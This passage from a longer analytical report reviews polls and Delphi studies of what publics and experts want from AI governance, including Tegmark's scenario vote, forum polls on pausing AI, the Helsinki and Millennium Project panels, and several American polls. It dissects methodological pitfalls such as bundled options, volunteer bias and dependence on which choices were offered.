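Tegmark's page shows the results only as charts, without figures for the twelve futures, so the vote can't support a claim such as "most people want an Egalitarian Utopia". The list of futures still shows which preferences respondents could and could not express.

The table contains only two futures in which people prevent superintelligence from being built and remain in charge: an Orwellian police state and a society without modern technology. Anyone who wants elected governments to forbid superintelligence while keeping computers, hospitals and civil liberties has no option to vote for. The nearest alternative is the Gatekeeper, in which a superintelligence enforces the ban and technological progress stops forever. Neither Tool AI nor an international inspectorate would fit in the table. A low vote for "1984" would therefore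 be poor evidence of whether respondents want limits on AI research, since most people would reject the surveillance state whatever it banned.

Some of the one-line descriptions also include how the people living in that future feel about it. An AI has complete power in both the Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper scenarios, but most people approve of the dictator's rule, while the humans in the Zookeeper's care "lament their fate". If respondents preferred the dictator, they might be comfortable with an AI in control or just prefer a future whose inhabitants are content. This bundling is especially hard to undo because respondents can't disagree with the inhabitants.

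The survey's other questions were more useful here because respondents were asked directly whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control if it arrived. Comparing each person's answers to these questions with the scenario they chose would help separate their view of the power structure from their view of the rest of the scenario. If many people who chose the Benevolent Dictator also said that humans should stay in control, they probably chose it for the comfortable life, and it would be wrong to report that they wanted an AI to govern them.

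### Counting volunteers

Tegmark's 14,866 respondents were volunteers, so their views can differ from the public's by much more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about 0.8 percentage points. If 10 per cent of the public want AI to spread life through the cosmos, and these people are three times as likely as others to take a survey attached to a book about superintelligence, then 25 per cent of respondents will want it. Adding another 15,000 volunteers would reduce the random error but not this bias.

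Comparisons within the sample are only slightly safer. If technology enthusiasts are over-represented, they will inflate the vote for every future with advanced machines and depress the vote for Reversion. Adjusting the results to match the population's age and education wouldn't help if, among people of the same age and education, those who care about superintelligence are still the ones who answer. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of American adults, by contrast, the pollster selected the respondents.

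Volunteers' votes have some uses. A handful of sincere votes is enough to refute a claim that nobody holds a certain view. Votes can also reveal options that the organisers forgot, if people may add comments, and they can collect arguments. Transpolitica's open survey, *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, tells respondents that it is "not an opinion poll". It aims to support public discussion, not to measure how much opinion lies on each side, even among experts.

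### Two polls about slowing down AI

In August 2025, shortly before the Foresight Institute published its scenarios, the researcher David Denkenberger ran polls on two internet forums. One was LessWrong, where people from the "rationalist" movement discuss reasoning and AI. The other was the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some critics had accused both communities of wanting to speed up AI recklessly, and others had accused them of wanting to stop it altogether. Denkenberger hoped to find out what members wanted.

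On the effective altruism forum, respondents placed themselves on a scale with 21 positions. At one end governments would subsidise superintelligence everywhere and regulate nothing, and at the other nobody would ever build AGI. In between came measures such as legal liability for developers, a cap on the size of training runs, a ban on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and several kinds of pause. The percentages Denkenberger reported correspond to these numbers:

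| Position | Voters out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI in a safer American laboratory | 2 |
| Neutral: no subsidy and no regulation | 2 |
| Some regulation short of a pause | 12 |
| Pause if a certain event or threshold occurs | 8 |
| Pause now, in some form | 10 |
| Never build AGI | 5 |

On LessWrong, about 30 people voted on each proposal separately. The most popular was to pause AI now if the whole world did so. Pausing now in a single country had almost no support. The two proposals differ only in who takes part, so this is one of the few comparisons in such polls that isolates a feature of governance. These voters seem to have wanted an international arrangement, or at least to have thought a national one pointless.

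Support for a pause also depended on the reason for it. LessWrong voters strongly supported one after a major disaster, or if AI began to greatly speed up its own development, but almost none supported one in response to mass unemployment. The citizens in the British workshops, by contrast, liked the scenario "AI Disappoints" largely because people kept their jobs. Thirty website volunteers and 32 workshop recruits are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference is a good reason not to treat a specialist forum as a substitute for the public.

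The poll results partly refute the critics. Many voters wanted a pause, so not everyone in these communities wants to race ahead, and LessWrong voters strongly opposed never building AGI, so they don't all want to abolish it either. Denkenberger was rightly cautious about concluding more, and warned that voters might differ from the rest of their community.

### Why people who like Tool AI may not vote to ban agents

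Petrini and Erkers wrote that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. Commenting on elteerkers's announcement, Denkenberger called this "very interesting" because a ban on AI agents had done badly in two polls. It received one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum and almost none on LessWrong. A future with AI tools but no agents seems to require something like that ban, so the experts and the forum users appear to have wanted opposite things.

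Part of the contrast comes from how the votes were counted. With 39 voters and 21 positions, the average position received fewer than two votes, so a single vote for the ban doesn't show that voters rejected it. A voter who liked the ban but preferred a global pause could record only the pause. LessWrong let people vote on each proposal, but the site subtracts disagreement from agreement, so a total near zero can mean that ten people agreed and ten disagreed. Denkenberger's summary mentions "strong opposition" to never building AGI but not to the ban on agents, which suggests that opinion on the ban was divided.

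The two questions also went to different people. The experts had agreed to be interviewed for a project about alternatives to AGI, and their interviewers had written the scenario. Some of the experts had promoted the idea of Tool AI themselves. The forum users answered a short poll that included no scenario. No one answered both questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

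Denkenberger suggested the reason was that a ban sounds permanent, and that voters might have accepted a temporary one. Erkers, replying as elteerkers, agreed that the experts saw Tool AI mostly as an interim solution, and suspected they would have reacted differently to a future "locked in forever". She thought they wanted society to still be able to develop AGI later, when it was better prepared.

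The polls offer some support for this. On LessWrong, support fell as the proposed restriction got longer. A global pause was popular, shutting AI down for decades had moderate support, and never building AGI met strong opposition. One voter on the other forum said they chose "no regulations, no subsidy" only as a policy for the present, and expected to favour legal liability and even property rights for AI systems once agents had improved. Other voters may also have had an unstated time limit in mind. The proposed ban on agents gave no duration, so it isn't certain that people read it as permanent.

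Perhaps more importantly, the experts were judging a description of a future, while the forum users were voting on a ban. The Tool AI scenario describes faster science and dividends for every citizen. Forum voters saw only the ban, and because companies were already selling AI agents by then, it would have taken away a product that some of them used. The same person can consistently like the scenario and dislike the ban if they hope to reach that future by other means.

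Denkenberger found a related effect of wording in a separate poll on personal conduct, which received 27 votes. Between 67 and 74 per cent of voters thought it acceptable to work in an AI laboratory, and about half of those accepted work on making AI more capable, although hardly anyone in the main poll wanted to speed up AI. He pointed out that the main poll was about what would be best, while this one was about what was permissible. People often consider something permissible even if they would not recommend it. Similarly, the experts may have been judging which future was attractive, while the forum users were judging what governments should prohibit.

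A world of tools could also come about without a ban. The Foresight Institute asks what happens "if we choose to scale tools, not agents", but doesn't say in that sentence who "we" are. Developers could choose tools because customers prefer them, because governments pay for them, or because the law makes agents too expensive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre names four means: liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. Each would burden someone. Strict liability might make a company pay for any damage its agent causes, even if the company had been careful. Limits on access might mean that only approved hospitals could use a powerful medical system. A supporter of Tool AI might accept liability but object to limits on access, and a vote for the picture would not show this.

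Aguirre has also argued for closing off AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human capability. That is closer to a ban, but it would still allow an agent that only books train tickets. The scenario's definition is even looser, since developers are asked not to pursue "too much" general or agentic intelligence. People who agree with that phrase may have very different ideas of how much is too much, but a regulator would have to set a single limit.

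If the experts wanted Tool AI only for a time, they would also need a way to end that period. A government could set a date in advance, a panel of scientists could certify that AGI had become safe, or citizens could vote. Someone who trusts the scientists may not trust the government. Most of the pauses in Denkenberger's polls had a condition for starting or no condition at all. Only one proposal included a condition for ending the pause. It would shut AI down for decades until something changed radically, such as the genetic enhancement of human intelligence.

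## Experts rating what is desirable and what is likely

A Policy Delphi surveys a panel of informed people, usually in two or more rounds, who rate how desirable possible developments are and, separately, how likely they are. The same people therefore give both preferences and forecasts, whereas the Foresight Institute's came from different people. One such panel strongly wanted international control of AI and a role for citizens in European decisions, but doubted that either would happen.

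### Advocates instead of experts

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the original Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without holding a meeting. A small team sends the experts a questionnaire and then a summary of the answers, and the experts can revise what they said. They don't learn who gave which answer. Early users mostly asked technical questions and hoped that the experts would come to agree.

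The American operations researcher Murray Turoff introduced a version of the Delphi method for policy questions in 1969 and described it in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975). Turoff argued that on a policy issue there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An economist can estimate what an AI inspectorate would cost, but an economist who says that cost should settle the matter is acting as an advocate. A Policy Delphi therefore aims to bring out the strongest opposing views and leaves the decision to whoever commissioned it. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes agreement unlikely.

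Turoff intended the method as preparation for committee meetings, because committees had become too large and too short of time to hear every view. Junior members dislike contradicting their superiors, and people find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in public. People are also reluctant to raise an idea that may turn out to be idiotic. Anonymous written answers remove much of this pressure.

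Asking experts about desirability and probability separately shows whether they disagree about what is good or about what is feasible. For example, two officials may both oppose a world inspectorate for AI, one because they think it is wrong to let foreigners into national data centres, and the other because they are sure China would refuse, even though they would love to have an inspectorate.

### The Demos Helsinki panel

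Researchers at Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, applied the method to European AI governance in mid-2024 (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, *Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 specialists in digital policy, and 29 took part, giving 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second. Ten of the 29 worked for think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine were academics, seven were policymakers from the European Commission and Parliament, and three came from industry.

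In the first round, the panel rated eight statements about the future on two scales, from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely). The table gives the averages.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of the decade, treaties or international bodies provide robust global governance of AI | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
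| Public digital infrastructure, open-source systems and shared data become a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach still works as general-purpose AI improves | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| In the next few years, safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
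| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and investors away | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

Of the panel, 86 per cent rated robust global governance desirable or very desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely or very likely. Severe restrictions on ever larger models were rated desirable by 48 per cent and likely by 9 per cent. The published average implies that one more person thought the restrictions very likely, which would bring the second figure to about 14 per cent. Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two ratings the desirability–probability gap, and conclude that the policies experts want most are among those they consider least feasible.

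The top two rows of the table fit that conclusion, but the restrictions on large models don't. Of the six developments that the panel on the whole wanted, they were the least popular and the least expected. The average probability ratings for all six lie between 2.68 and 3.23, and with 22 answers each has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so their order could easily have been different. The panel was far surer of its one pessimistic forecast, that AI would outpace governments, which about 81 per cent thought likely or very likely and 86 per cent considered undesirable.

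An average near 3 also means something different on each scale. On the desirability scale it means indifference, while on the probability scale the questionnaire labelled it "neutral", which could mean an even chance or no idea. For the probability of global governance, 36 per cent chose 3, about as many as chose the two "unlikely" answers combined. These experts were unsure whether the world would get robust AI governance, rather than convinced that it would not.

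The study's measure of agreement has a similar weakness. Ojanen and colleagues report high consensus when more than 80 per cent of answers fall in two neighbouring categories. On the restrictions, 41 per cent of the experts answered "unlikely" and 41 per cent "neutral". This counts as high consensus, even though half of that group took no position on whether the restrictions were likely.

### Global governance in general and in particular

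Few people who want AI governed at all would object to "robust" global governance, and the statement allowed it to come through treaties or a body such as the UN. In the second round, the researchers asked how important particular forums could be for global cooperation. On a scale from 1 to 5, cooperation on technical standards averaged 3.63, international agreements 3.58, a new scientific body 3.42 and a network of AI safety institutes 3.37. Wide cooperation through the UN system came last at 2.79. This round asked about importance rather than desirability, and some of the panel had changed, but the enthusiasm for global governance evidently did not extend to the UN, the first questionnaire's own example.

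The item on a scientific body gave two examples, an "Intergovernmental Panel for Climate Change for AI" and a "CERN for AI". The first would assess existing research, while the second might build AI systems itself. An expert who wanted only one of them had no good way to answer. This may be partly why ratings varied more for this item than for any other forum. In written comments on a different question, two members argued for a CERN for AI, one proposing a budget of 100 billion euros over ten years. The other preferred it to a European competitor to the American companies, since that competitor would face the same commercial pressures.

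The experts also disagreed about the purpose of global cooperation. On average, they slightly disagreed that it should focus mainly on the risks of frontier models, but opinions were well spread. One member called the talk of safety "partly reductive" but thought it was the framework that could make cooperation possible. A similar division may explain the lukewarm response to the statement on restricting large models. That statement mentioned open-source models, and one respondent wrote that the major risk was concentrated power, which called for policies on open AI development.

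### When experts have to rank

The experts rated citizen participation highly, but they ranked it last when asked to put five aspects of AI governance in order of importance. It came behind transparency and fairness, the safety of advanced models, control of computing power and data, and measures against concentrated power.

This is not a contradiction, because a person can find all five aspects very desirable and still have to put one of them last. Ministers with a limited budget need rankings, which show what people would sacrifice for something as well as whether they would welcome it. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the experts preferred technical levers when they had to choose, perhaps because participation seemed less feasible. One expert gave a different reason, that it mattered even more to define the mechanisms that citizens' views could feed into.

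However, the ranking itself is weak evidence. The researchers added up the ranks that 21 people gave, so a lower score is better. If everyone had answered at random, each aspect would have scored about 21 × 3 = 63. Transparency and fairness, which ranked first, scored 59, and participation scored 66. The totals also don't show how strongly the experts disagreed. The spread of the ranks implies that at least a quarter of the experts put transparency and fairness first and at least a quarter put it last. Many put safety in the middle.

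Participation did much better in another question from the same round, which asked the experts to choose and rank the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. The lack of ways for citizens and civil society to take part was chosen by 45 per cent. Only the concentration of power in American AI companies was chosen more often, by 55 per cent. This question also forced the experts to choose, so forced choice alone can't explain why participation did poorly in the other one. An expert may consider participation only moderately important and still see a large gap, because the EU has so little of it.

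The rating therefore covered whether new mechanisms such as citizen panels would be desirable, the ranking covered how important participation is in general, and the list of gaps covered what the EU lacks. To isolate the effect of the format, a researcher would have to give half of a much larger panel a rating task and the other half a ranking task, with the same wording and criterion. The Helsinki team dropped ranking in the second round because members had complained that it was difficult and that they considered many options equal.

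### Two surveys more than two rounds

Linstone and Turoff avoid a strict definition of Delphi, but say it usually includes feedback on individual contributions, some assessment of the group's view, a chance to revise one's answers, and some anonymity. The Helsinki study only partly fit this description. The researchers referred to general findings from the first round in the second questionnaire, but did not return the full results for the panel to reconsider. Instead, they asked new questions and let new people join, so only 12 of the 19 second-round respondents had taken part before.

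They did this because the first round had produced a great deal of text, the second was meant to go into concrete policies, and newcomers might add views that the original panel lacked. They also saw no systematic difference between the ratings of newcomers and returning members. But the desirability and probability ratings come from a single round. We don't know whether someone who gave global governance a 2 for probability would have raised it after reading a good argument from someone who gave it a 4, or whether people would have remained enthusiastic about it after reading a list of objections. The ratings have not been tested against new information or over time, so they should count as the first answers of people who know the subject well.

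The study also found more agreement than its designers had expected, which is only partly welcome because the method is meant to produce opposition. In the second round, 80 per cent disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, but only one person from industry took part in that round. Turoff would have wanted somebody on the panel to make the best case for self-regulation.

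### The institutions since 2024

None of the fixed periods named in the eight statements has ended, but some of the institutions have changed. The AI Act allowed the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, to fine the makers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The panel had rated money and staff for enforcement as the most important condition for keeping the Act useful, and 67 per cent called them very important. In 2025, however, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its digital laws, and Ojanen and colleagues warn that it could take away some of the enforcement tools the authorities need. They also think the panel's doubts about restrictions on large models have been borne out so far.

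In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can bind a state or a company, so they arguably fall short of robust global governance. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a separate expert panel on AGI, which reported to a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. Its members, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, served in a personal capacity.

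### Turning answers into images

The Helsinki panel judged statements that researchers had written, whereas the Finnish futures researcher Petri Tapio uses a panel's ratings to write the scenarios. In *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, Tapio (2003) worries that futures researchers choose scenarios according to their own views and oversimplify their material. In his method, each panel member gives a probable value and a preferable value for several indicators at a future date. A computer then sorts similar answers into clusters, and the researcher writes up each cluster as an image of the future. The method is "disaggregative" because it keeps differing answers apart instead of averaging them.

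This invented example has five experts and two indicators for 2035. The first indicator is the percentage of very large training runs that an outside body inspects, and the second is the percentage of the world's AI computing power that is publicly owned. Each pair of numbers follows that order.

| Expert | Probable | Preferable |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 5 | 90, 60 |
| Boris | 20, 10 | 80, 70 |
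| Clara | 15, 10 | 85, 10 |
| David | 80, 15 | 90, 5 |
| Elena | 10, 15 | 20, 10 |

The average preferable future has 73 per cent of runs inspected and 31 per cent of computing power publicly owned, but none of the five experts wants this future. Anna and Boris want about twice as much public ownership, and the other three want hardly any.

Cluster analysis begins with all ten pairs as separate points on a graph and repeatedly joins the points or groups that lie closest together. For example, the distance between Anna's and Boris's preferable futures is the square root of 10² + 10², or about 14. The distance between Anna's and Clara's is the square root of 5² + 50², or about 50. The researcher might stop at three clusters.

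| Image | Average values | Who wants it | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI, few inspections | 15, 10 | Elena | Anna, Boris, Clara, Elena |
| Private AI under inspection | 85, 10 | Clara, David | David |
| Public AI under inspection | 85, 65 | Anna, Boris | Nobody |

The results show the gap between what the experts want and what they expect in a form that a government could use. Four of the five want nearly all large runs inspected, but they disagree about ownership, and only David expects the inspections to happen. One more merger would have combined the two images that include inspection, because their centres are 55 points apart and each is farther than that from the first image. The results would then no longer show the dispute over ownership. The computer measures the distances, but a person decides when to stop merging, which indicators to ask about, and what to call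 the images.

Tapio had already tried this approach on climate policy. In a two-round Delphi reported in *Climate and traffic* (Tapio, 2002), interest groups gave figures for carbon dioxide emissions from Finnish transport, among other things, along with their arguments. Tapio grouped the figures into six clusters and attached the arguments to them. Researchers still use Delphi answers in this way. Schmalz et al. (2020) describe a procedure for building scenarios that includes cluster analysis, and note that projections a panel disagrees on may be especially valuable.

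In Daniel's analysis of experts' comments, the software could combine themes that no single expert had mentioned together. Tapio's method avoids this for the figures, since each point on the graph is one person's whole answer. An image may still combine arguments from people who gave similar numbers for different reasons, and it may combine one person's hope with another's forecast, as the example does with Clara's hope and David's forecast. To find out whether people want a future, a researcher has to keep track of which points were preferences. The images are then good candidates for testing with other people, because they cover positions that somebody on the panel holds.

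### An open panel on general intelligence

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, used a faster form of Delphi called a Real-Time Delphi to study how the world might govern AGI. The questionnaire stays online, and participants can return at any time before the deadline to read others' comments and revise their own answers. Linstone and Turoff described such a system in 1975. It avoids the delay between rounds, but organisers have to settle the form of the discussion in advance, whereas a team that runs separate rounds can adapt the next questionnaire to what the panel has said.

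The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) covers the second phase of the project's work, a questionnaire that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The project wrote the questionnaire after interviewing or collecting statements from 55 AGI specialists. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. About 39 per cent came from Europe, 22 per cent from North America, 19 per cent from Latin America, 17 per cent from Asia and 3 per cent from Africa. Three quarters of those who stated their gender were men.

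The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) recruited participants through the organisation's national branches but also invited anyone studying or working on the subject, so the panel was partly self-selected. A notice on the effective altruism forum, *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance*, told readers that they could skip any question. The panel included AI researchers, diplomats, consultants and science fiction writers, and this range of expertise shows in some of the answers. Sixty per cent gave a 9 or 10 out of 10 to a rule that AGI must respect Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. One participant objected that Asimov had invented the laws as a plot device and repeatedly showed how badly they worked.

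Participants rated how effective each of five global models would be, with 179 to 190 people answering for each. The last column of the table shows the average rating on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and others, assisted by specialised AI systems that check compliance | 51% | 19% | 3.43 |
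| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 25% | 3.29 |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 3.26 |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 36% | 3.07 |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and for narrower AI | 41% | 26% | 3.16 |

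The Millennium Project ranked the models by their share of high ratings, which puts the supervised chip centres fourth. They have the lowest average rating, however, because they also received by far the most low ratings. No model did badly or had a large lead, since around 30 per cent of people answered "50/50" for most models.

A UN agency and AGI that nobody owns received almost the same ratings, although they are opposite approaches. The panel may have contained two camps of similar size, or many people may have thought that both could work. The published totals fit either explanation. Asking the panel to rank the options or choose between pairs of them would have helped to show which explanation is right.

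The word "effective" causes a larger problem, because the ratings measure neither desirability nor probability. The comments suggest that participants considered both. One person wrote of the chip centres that the genie was already out of the bottle, which is a doubt about feasibility. Another said that the centres would limit economic growth, which is a reason not to want them even if they worked. On AGI that nobody owns, someone commented that it would probably happen anyway. A participant who gave the chip centres a low rating might have considered them impossible, useless or harmful, and Turoff's separate questions were meant to distinguish such reasons.

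The winning model also combines two features. One participant liked the idea of using specialised AI for particular governance tasks but thought it would be very hard to decide who should sit on the body. Another doubted that such AI could carry out the requirements, because judging whether an AGI had broken a rule might mean judging whether it had violated an ethical principle.

Participants supported single rules much more firmly than the models. A rule that an AGI must be unable to disable its off-switch received a 9 or 10 from 75 per cent of participants, and a rule that it must identify itself as AI received one from 74 per cent. The share was 47 per cent for unannounced inspections and 38 per cent for a power to intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders. The scale differs from the one used for the models, but the order of the rules shows that participants agreed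 most readily on how an AGI should behave, and less on what an authority might do to enforce it. Several of these questions also assumed a UN agency that certifies national licences, so someone who opposed the agency could only say which powers it should have if it existed.

The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025) reports that a third phase produced five alternative scenarios. The project had planned to base them on both earlier phases, so here too it used the panel's answers to develop new images of the future.

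### Warning, call to act, or choice of panel

When experts want something but don't expect it, a government could take that gap as a warning not to rely on it happening. A company that plans around robust global rules by 2030 might be unprepared if they don't arrive. But the gap could also be a reason to act. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that talk of a race towards AGI has narrowed what experts think possible, since the policies they want might mean losing the race. If so, low expectations could help bring about the outcome experts fear. Seven members of the panel worked in the Commission or the Parliament, and had some influence over whether citizen panels would exist.

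A probability rating doesn't show what the expert assumes governments will do. Suppose two experts both give a treaty a 20 per cent chance. The first thinks the chance would be 60 per cent with a determined European campaign and 10 per cent without one. This expert puts the chance of such a campaign at 20 per cent, so the overall estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent. The second thinks the chance is 20 per cent whatever Europe does. The first view is a reason to campaign, while the second is a reason to prepare for having no treaty. Asking experts for the chance of a treaty with and without the campaign would reveal this difference.

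The choice of panel also affects the gap. Executives might make the same forecast as the Helsinki experts but dislike the idea of a treaty, and then there would be no gap. Other panels have wanted different things. Ojanen and colleagues mention a 2023 Delphi study on the ethics of AI by Stahl and colleagues, in which formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least supported measures. Panels of people who care enough about AI governance to answer a long questionnaire probably also contain a larger share of its supporters than the public does.

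Experts' expectations are easier to defend as expert judgement than their preferences, because people who follow negotiations in Brussels or New York know things about a treaty's chances that others don't. They also have better information about its likely effects, which helps in judging whether it is desirable, but they have no special authority over how much those effects matter. A panel's preferences are most useful when its members come from known, opposing sides and the results are reported separately for each side. The Helsinki study had three people from industry among its 29 participants, so it could not show whether companies share the wish for global governance or only the doubt that it will happen.

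## Polls that offer a short list of governance regimes

The Helsinki experts worked in digital policy, so their wishes may differ from those of people who rarely think about AI. National polls reach those people too, but pollsters get only a few minutes with each respondent. They therefore describe each governance regime in a phrase or a few sentences and ask people to pick from a short list. Several organisations have run such polls in the United States since 2025. Most respondents want somebody to oversee advanced AI, but which regime they seem to want depends a great deal on the other options.

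### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a standing panel at the RAND Corporation, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They asked how important it is that a responsible body monitors and oversees AI systems that rival or exceed human capability. 78 per cent of respondents rated this at 6 or more out of 10, including 48 per cent who gave it a 10.

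Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The seven answers, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public–private partnership, private firms, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above", followed by the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

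Sargent and colleagues report that more than half chose one of the two partnerships, but they seem to mean more than half of those who named a preference. They show the separate shares only in a chart. If 30 per cent of the sample had chosen "none of the above", for example, the partnerships would need only a little over 35 per cent of the sample to have "more than half" of the rest. The total also depends on grouping the two partnerships because each has several members. A public–private partnership could just as well be grouped with private firms, since companies would help to run the systems in both. Someone who chose one partnership may also strongly dislike the other.

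### No opinion, distrust or a missing answer

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. The list had no "don't know", so no other answer fit people without a view. But people who distrust every institution on the list would have ticked the same box. A government might win over people without a view by explaining its plans, while those who distrust the institutions may have heard the plans and not believed them.

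The researchers' statistical model gives some support to both readings. It estimates how a characteristic changes the odds that someone picks a given answer instead of "none of the above", holding other characteristics constant. People who thought it more important for the United States to lead in AI were more likely to pick each of the six other answers, including a foreign government. A wish for American leadership should hardly make a foreign government more attractive, so it seems likelier that people who didn't care about the subject ticked "none of the above" and the rest named somebody.

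Judging by the ratings for monitoring, some people chose "none of the above" because they didn't trust companies or foreign governments with AI. If the answer only showed a lack of interest, people who cared more about monitoring should have chosen it less. They did prefer a multinational partnership or the US government to it, but each extra point in their rating of monitoring lowered the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" by about 9 per cent, and the odds of choosing a foreign government over it by about 31 per cent.

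A poll that let people say they trusted no one suggests that distrust is common. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), one in five American adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35 per cent among people who had never used AI, but it was also 26 per cent among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, and ignorance can't explain that second figure. Some respondents may have been careless, since *Appendix C* to an older American survey on AI found that answers such as "none of the above" were associated with signs of inattention, measured by how long people took to finish.

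A simpler possible explanation is that some RAND respondents chose "none of the above" because they wanted an operator that wasn't listed, such as a group of scientists. The list had no non-profit or scientific body, even though the question about monitoring named "a non-profit organization" as an example of a responsible overseer. Both are popular choices in other polls. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, international scientific organisations came first when people said who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report from a non-profit that works on AI policy, found that Americans trusted independent experts and non-profits most to ensure safeguards. Offering "don't know", "I trust none of these" and "someone else" as separate answers would have distinguished people who wanted a different operator from those who were unsure or distrusted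 every option.

### Running AI and regulating it

The question was about operating AI, but Sargent and colleagues present the answers as views on who should oversee it. They chose the wording because they thought the public would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and because some proposals would restrict who may run the most capable models. But someone may want a company to run the model and a government agency to inspect it, just as airlines fly aircraft that an agency has certified. That person could truthfully answer "private firms" and still want strict public regulation.

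Government gets more support when the question is about regulation. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, 62 per cent wanted the federal government to set safety standards and 24 per cent wanted companies to set their own. People also put considerable trust in government in a survey about who should judge whether an AI model is safe, covered in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese about the bodies involved in governing AI globally and found that both groups trusted their own government most and their rival's least.

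Splitting government into several answer options can also change the apparent winner of a poll. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI. Asked who should oversee the technology, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Industry came first, but the three public options together had 61 per cent. Not all of that 61 per cent would necessarily have supported a single federal regulator, because someone who trusts their state government may trust the federal government less than the tech industry.

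### Rivalry with China

A multinational partnership did well in the RAND survey, although the people surveyed were also keen on American leadership. Among them, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 72 per cent rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high.

In the model, each point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14 per cent, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 11 per cent. A five-point difference therefore nearly doubles the odds for the US government (e<sup>5 × 0.135</sup> ≈ 1.96). The estimate for the multinational partnership was slightly negative, but too small to distinguish from zero.

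Sargent and colleagues suggest that competitive tensions may have to ease before Americans accept governance by non-American institutions. Their results only partly support this, because concern about China made American institutions more attractive but didn't clearly move people from a multinational partnership to "none of the above". Respondents also had to guess who the partners would be. People who worry about China may have imagined an alliance of democracies, while others may have imagined something like the UN, with China as a member. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who knew more about AI were no more worried about China than others, so this concern is probably about China in general.

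Fathom asked more directly what Americans would give up for international control. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 2,036 people first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw some of the drawbacks, and finally chose between competing positions. When no drawbacks were mentioned, 83 per cent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. But when asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own course, only 49 per cent chose coordination, while 41 per cent chose US control.

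The AI Policy Institute's respondents supported shared safety standards by 55 to 26 per cent, even after reading that the standards might give foreign governments influence over American companies and let China pull ahead. The two results are compatible because shared standards require countries to give up less than full coordination does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that people in the seven-country experiment tended to prefer international collaboration.

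### The same ban against two alternatives

The clearest measured case of menu dependence concerns local data centres. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. They chose between pairs of policies, and the option to allow no new data centres in their community was worded the same way each time.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
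|---|---|---|---|
| No data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Data centres with guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the other option included safeguards. Depending on which question it cited, a newspaper could accurately report that most voters want to keep data centres out (first row) or that more voters would let them in (second row).

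This can happen without anyone changing their mind. The following electorate of 100 people would give exactly the results in the first two rows.

| People | Number | Ban or no rules? | Ban or guardrails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want no data centre whatever the rules | 38 | Ban | Ban |
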